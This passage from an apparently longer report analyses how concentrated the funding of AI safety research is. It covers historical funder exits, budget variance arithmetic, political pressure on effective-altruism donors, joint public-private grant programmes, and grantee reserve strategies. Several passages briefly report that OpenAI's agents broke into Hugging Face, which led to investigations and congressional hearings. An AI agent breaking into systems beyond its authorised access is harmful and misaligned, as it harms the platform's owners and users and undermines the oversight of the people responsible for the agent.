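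The $1 billion that the Picower Foundation supposedly held was less than 0.2% of American foundation assets, so its disappearance hardly affected the national figures. But the foundation's grantees lost their funder within days, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees did 14 years later.

The two frauds also suggest different precautions. Grantees could have known that FTX's donors had made their money from the business that failed. JEHT and Picower looked like ordinary, well-run foundations, and their grantees could hardly have known that one manager held so much of the money. In both cases, grantees would have learned something useful by asking how their main funder invested its assets, though few grantees feel able to ask.

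### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The closest parallel to AI safety is probably the MacArthur Foundation's decision to stop funding work on nuclear weapons. It had supported the field since the 1980s. Politico reported in 2021 that the foundation had made 231 grants worth about $100 million between 2014 and 2020, and provided 40% to 55% of all non-government funding for nuclear policy.

MacArthur was not short of money when it announced its exit that summer. Its ambitious aim was to reduce the world's stocks of nuclear bomb materials, and an evaluation found no clear path to achieving this. The foundation made final grants to support organisations until the end of 2023. This gave them more than two years to adapt, far more notice than UKRI or the American agencies gave their researchers.

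The field could not find a donor of similar size in two years. The Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund remained, and newer funders such as Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge began to support nuclear work, but on a smaller scale. Russia invaded Ukraine seven months after the announcement and made nuclear threats, so the field was losing its largest funder just as the danger became more obvious. MacArthur still did not reverse its decision. Greater need evidently doesn't guarantee more money if the main donor has concluded that its grants aren't working.

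AI safety could face the same judgement. Much of its research aims to prevent events that have not happened, so a funder could spend $1 billion without being able to show that it had reduced the risk. AI safety has more prospective donors than nuclear policy had, including people who made their money in AI and understand the subject. But they would have much more to replace if the largest funder left, because the required increase in giving grows very quickly with that funder's share. If the share is *s*, the remaining funders must increase their giving by a fraction *s* / (1 − *s*) to restore the total.

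| Field | Share of the largest funder | Increase the others need if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An invented field with many funders | 10% | 11% |
| Nuclear policy, around the middle of the range for MacArthur | 50% | 100% |
| AI safety in 2026, if every estimate comes true | 56% | 126% |
| AI safety in 2025, as estimated | 72% | 260% |

A few existing donors could provide an 11% increase in a good year, but a 260% increase would require funders to hire staff, learn about the work of dozens of new applicants and perhaps persuade their own boards to change strategy. Even if the funders had enough money, some grantees would run out of money before the funders were ready. A dominant funder that wants to leave without destroying much of the field would therefore have to reduce its grants over several years and, well before announcing an exit date, start helping the other funders grow.

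## Whether the two sources fail together or can replace each other

A research group that loses its largest donor is much more likely to survive if its government grant continues. The grant offers less protection if donors and governments tend to cut in the same years. Variance is the simplest way to calculate how much a link between two sources matters, although it was too crude to be one of the five tests.

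### A budget from two sources

For an organisation that gets its money from donors and a government, the variance is

V = a²s² + b²t² + 2abrst

- V is the variance of the yearly percentage change in the whole budget. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical yearly swing.
- a is the share of the budget that comes from donors, and b is the share that comes from the government.
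- s is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the donors' money, and t is the same for the government's.
- r is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they move independently, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

In this example, an organisation gets 60% of its money from philanthropy and 40% from public sources. The typical yearly swings, 30% for philanthropic money and 10% for public money, are guesses chosen for illustration. The philanthropic part contributes 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points and the public part 0.4 × 10 = 4. With r at 0.5, V is 18² + 4² + 2 × 0.5 × 18 × 4 = 412, and its square root is 20.3. The last column uses a 30% swing for public money too.

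| Correlation | Variance | Typical swing in the budget | Typical swing if public money is as unsteady as donors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 18.4% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 412 | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 484 | 22.0% | 30.0% |

With donors alone, the budget would swing by 30%. If public money is fairly steady, it reduces the swing even at a correlation of 1, because it replaces less steady donor money. The correlation then makes only a modest difference. If public money is as unsteady as donor money, it helps only to the extent that the two move separately, and not at all at a correlation of 1. The steadier case may fit a national institute, whose budget has moved little so far. The less steady case is closer to a university team with a single, all-or-nothing public grant.

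Correlation averages over good and bad years, so it can hide what happens in a crash. Suppose the organisation's donors cut their giving by 48%, as in the earlier example where AI shares fell 60%.

| Public money in the same year | Fall in the whole budget | How long six months of reserves would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| rises by 20% | 20.8% | 29 months |
| stays level | 28.8% | 21 months |
| falls by 20% | 36.8% | 16 months |

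### What could move both at once

The growth many grantees hope for depends on the stock market. Berger told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modelled projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a non-profit which has a $36 million grant. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

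A crash would reduce tax revenue too, because investors would have fewer gains to tax. American receipts from capital gains tax fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com crash. But Congress continued its doubling of the NIH budget in those years, and it gave NIH extra money in the 2009 recession. The federal government can borrow through a bad year, and closing CAISI would save it almost nothing. Britain was less generous after the financial crisis. Its 2010 spending review, about two years after the banks had failed, froze the science budget in cash terms for four years. A grantee might therefore use up its savings to survive its donors' losses and have none left when public funding tightens.

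The effect of a crash on political interest in safety is harder to predict. Ministers might conclude that the dangers had been exaggerated, as the share prices had been. But Congress created a consumer protection agency after the financial crisis because voters blamed the banks. A crash caused by disappointing models would probably reduce interest in safety, while one caused by a disaster could increase it.

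A serious incident can raise public funding without any crash. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, 51 House Democrats signed letters demanding answers from the two companies and calling for hearings. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Britain's extra £120 million for AISI followed in October.

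Public and private money both grew over 2025 and 2026, but they didn't always move together. In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants while British ministers planned a 9% cut for AISI. In 2026 Longview's running total rose by about $177 million in the first half of the year, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain that increase. A more likely common cause is AI progress, which makes donors richer and politicians more concerned. If so, the two sources are positively correlated, and a long stall in AI could slowly reduce both. But a few years of figures are far too little to estimate the correlation.

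### Political pressure on donors

Foundations don't depend on a yearly vote, but Congress sets their taxes. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have raised the tax on large foundations' investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10%, the rate for those with at least $5 billion in assets. Conservative groups helped to stop the increase. The Philanthropy Roundtable, which supports free markets, led a coalition that told senators the tax was "antithetical to conservative values", according to Fortune (2025). Senate Republicans removed the increase from their version, and the law Trump signed in July did not include it, according to the Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies counts roughly five provisions that would have directly affected foundations, of which only a wider tax on salaries above $1 million became law.

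The proposal would have mattered to grantees because foundations can count the tax towards the 5% they must pay out each year. The Washington Times (2025) reports one foundation executive's warning that giving could fall as a result. A foundation with $10 billion in assets and $500 million in taxable income, paying out only the $500 million minimum, would owe about $7 million at 1.39%, leaving $493 million to distribute. At 10% it would owe $50 million, leaving $450 million, or 9% less. The higher rate would also have penalised foundations for selling shares that had risen in value, which is the best protection against a crash. Holland & Knight's *Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Blum, Hellmuth and colleagues, 2025) described the larger changes as averted "for now".

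The pressure became more personal in September 2026, when senior figures in the administration began to attack effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, and many AI safety donors have ties to it. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials cast its followers as the enemy. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A memo that circulated in the White House blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline", though it was written by a political adviser who did not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

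In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas inspired the movement, dates the hostility to the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from AI company staff that followed it. If he is right, the events that helped AISI get more money also made its private counterparts a political target.

No federal body appears to have opened an investigation of a foundation over its AI safety grants, but several have come close to the subject:

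- Two House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax agency, the IRS, on 22 September to investigate whether tax-exempt groups with Chinese links were paying for opposition to American data centres. According to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), a partisan account, they also asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of the money.
- The House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for documents about Sam Altman's possible conflicts of interest, as part of a wider inquiry into non-profits. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* quotes its chairman as wanting to ensure that money donated for charity did not go to "unintended uses". The inquiry does not concern the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants.
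- The House Ways and Means Committee considered bills in July that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding, according to Cohn (2026), in *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*. These could affect grantees of Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, or of Macroscopic Ventures, which is Swiss.

The IRS has gone further against other non-profits. Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes at least four criminal investigations in a campaign against the funding of political violence but does not name the targets. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators cite reports that Treasury officials were planning to challenge the tax-exempt status of the Open Society Foundations and other left-leaning groups. The senators point out that it is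 a crime for senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

That law gives donors some protection, but criticism alone can change what they fund. Moskovitz had already cited political risk when he withdrew from several areas in 2024. Old grants can also draw criticism. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacks Coefficient Giving over criminal justice grants that it stopped making in 2021. An AI research group can do little to protect itself from a dispute over its funder's earlier work on bail reform.

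So far American politics has moved the two sources in different directions, since the administration that attacks the donors' movement has also asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. A future president who disliked all AI safety work could put pressure on both. The donors' movement has not visibly shrunk, and Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in the autumn that it was growing again, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

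### When governments and donors share the bill

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a grant programme for safe AI with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in February 2023. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a plan to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year, of up to $1.5 million each for up to four years. NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. The donors could observe the process and read unattributed reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If the donors gave nothing else, their share would be a quarter of the planned total. An NSF award announcement, *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, lists 11 projects, on subjects ranging from power systems to generative AI.

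The programme took its last proposals in January 2024, near the end of its planned two years, and NSF has since archived it. The winners kept their grants, and GrantEngine, a site that copies public award records, lists one jointly funded project on self-driving vehicles that runs until July 2027. Researchers who would have applied later lost that chance. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a forum for university research on how to understand and control AI models, with projects worth $750,000 to $3 million. Public money for similar work was therefore available again after more than two years, this time for national security purposes.

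Donors who give through an agency also take on the agency's risks. NSF could presumably have ended a joint grant in 2025 under the same rule it used to end thousands of others, and Open Philanthropy could not have overruled it. If Open Philanthropy had paid the university directly, only the public half of the project's funding would have been at risk.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has many more partners. It started in July 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026, the institute announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants, and the UK government reported that £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. If OpenAI left without paying any of that, the fund would shrink by about a fifth, to £21.4 million, still more than it started with.

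But the Alignment Project's backers are less independent of each other than their number suggests. It lists Canadian and Australian government bodies and several philanthropic funds, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A slump in AI would hurt all four companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and Amazon contributed computing resources, which researchers can't use to pay salaries.

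Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory depends even more on such help. HM Treasury promised it £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised "up to" £200 million in credits. The laboratory can spend the credits only on the companies' own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The companies set the prices, so they can honour the promise in full and still provide less computing than the laboratory expected. If they withdrew and the laboratory had to buy even a quarter of the promised computing, it would cost £50 million, half of its public money. AISI also tests both companies' models, so ministers who want the credits have a reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies.

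Matching terms can make the loss of one funder much worse. If a donor promises £1 for every £1 of public money, the project loses £2 million when the government withdraws £1 million. The two contributions become perfectly correlated, even if the funders would otherwise have acted independently. A grantee can ask for a clause that keeps either funder's share in place for a year after the other leaves.

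### What a donor cannot pay for

If Congress halved CAISI's $10 million appropriation, a donor couldn't simply send the missing $5 million. Donors could easily afford it, since the whole appropriation is less than 2% of the estimated $554 million that private funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

American officials must normally deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and only Congress can let them spend it. An agency may not add outside money to its appropriation unless a law allows it to accept gifts. NSF and the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent, both have such laws, which is why NSF could take Open Philanthropy's grant. Other rules still mostly prevent outsiders from paying federal employees' salaries and agencies from accepting unpaid work. Congress also allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million in 2026, so a cautious government lawyer could advise against a gift meant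 to get around that limit.

Universities and some non-profits may lend staff to federal agencies and keep paying their salaries. This is probably the most practical way for private money to help, but it can look like buying influence. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies, and critics accused the donors of steering policy towards their own concerns. British departments can accept donations more easily, as the Alignment Project shows, though they still need the Treasury's agreement and Parliament's authority to spend the money.

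A gift would not give the donor control over the agency's work either. No donor could have made CAISI publish the assessments that the administration held back in June 2026. CAISI can discuss secret intelligence with other parts of the government, and the EU AI Office can demand documents from companies and fine them. A private institute would have neither power, even with ten times CAISI's budget. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. OpenAI chose Redwood Research as an investigator, for example, but does not have to choose it next time.

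Governments would have more trouble replacing the donors. Congress would need to spend 40 times CAISI's appropriation to match the estimated $400 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Federal grants generally cannot pay for lobbying, and few ministers want to fund groups that criticize them. If private money disappeared, university research might continue on public grants, but most advocacy groups and small experimental projects would close.

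### What a grantee can do

Reserves are easiest to compare in months of spending. If a funder that supplies a share *f* of the budget leaves, a reserve of *m* months lasts *m* / *f* months. Six months of reserves therefore last 24 months if the funder supplied 25% of the budget, but only seven and a half if it supplied 80%. An organisation needs almost ten months of reserves to have a year to replace a funder that supplied 80% of its budget.

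A limit on any one funder's share has the same effect, but not everyone can adopt one. If no grantee had taken more than half its money from Coefficient Giving in 2025, when other funders gave an estimated $154 million, Coefficient Giving could have placed at most $154 million instead of $400 million, and the field would have turned away $246 million. It makes more sense for a dependent group to accept the large grant, save part of it if the terms allow, and reduce the funder's share as other funders appear.

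The limit should apply to the original source of the money rather than the organisation that makes the grant, because grants from Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons, for example, can both come from Moskovitz. A grantee can also spread its risk across countries, since a British public grant does not depend on Congress.

Recipients are less likely to lose all their funding in a single bad year if their grants end at different times. If a recipient has three equal three-year grants and one ends each year, a funding freeze of a few months would threaten only a third of its income. An American public grant that comes up for renewal between October and March often does so under a stopgap spending law, so it is safer to have a private grant that runs through that winter.

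Most of the reserve has to come from donors, because federal grants pay for a project's costs and do not allow contributions to a general contingency fund. An organisation that started in 2026 and each year saved an amount equal to 10% of its spending would need five years, until 2031, to build up six months of reserves.
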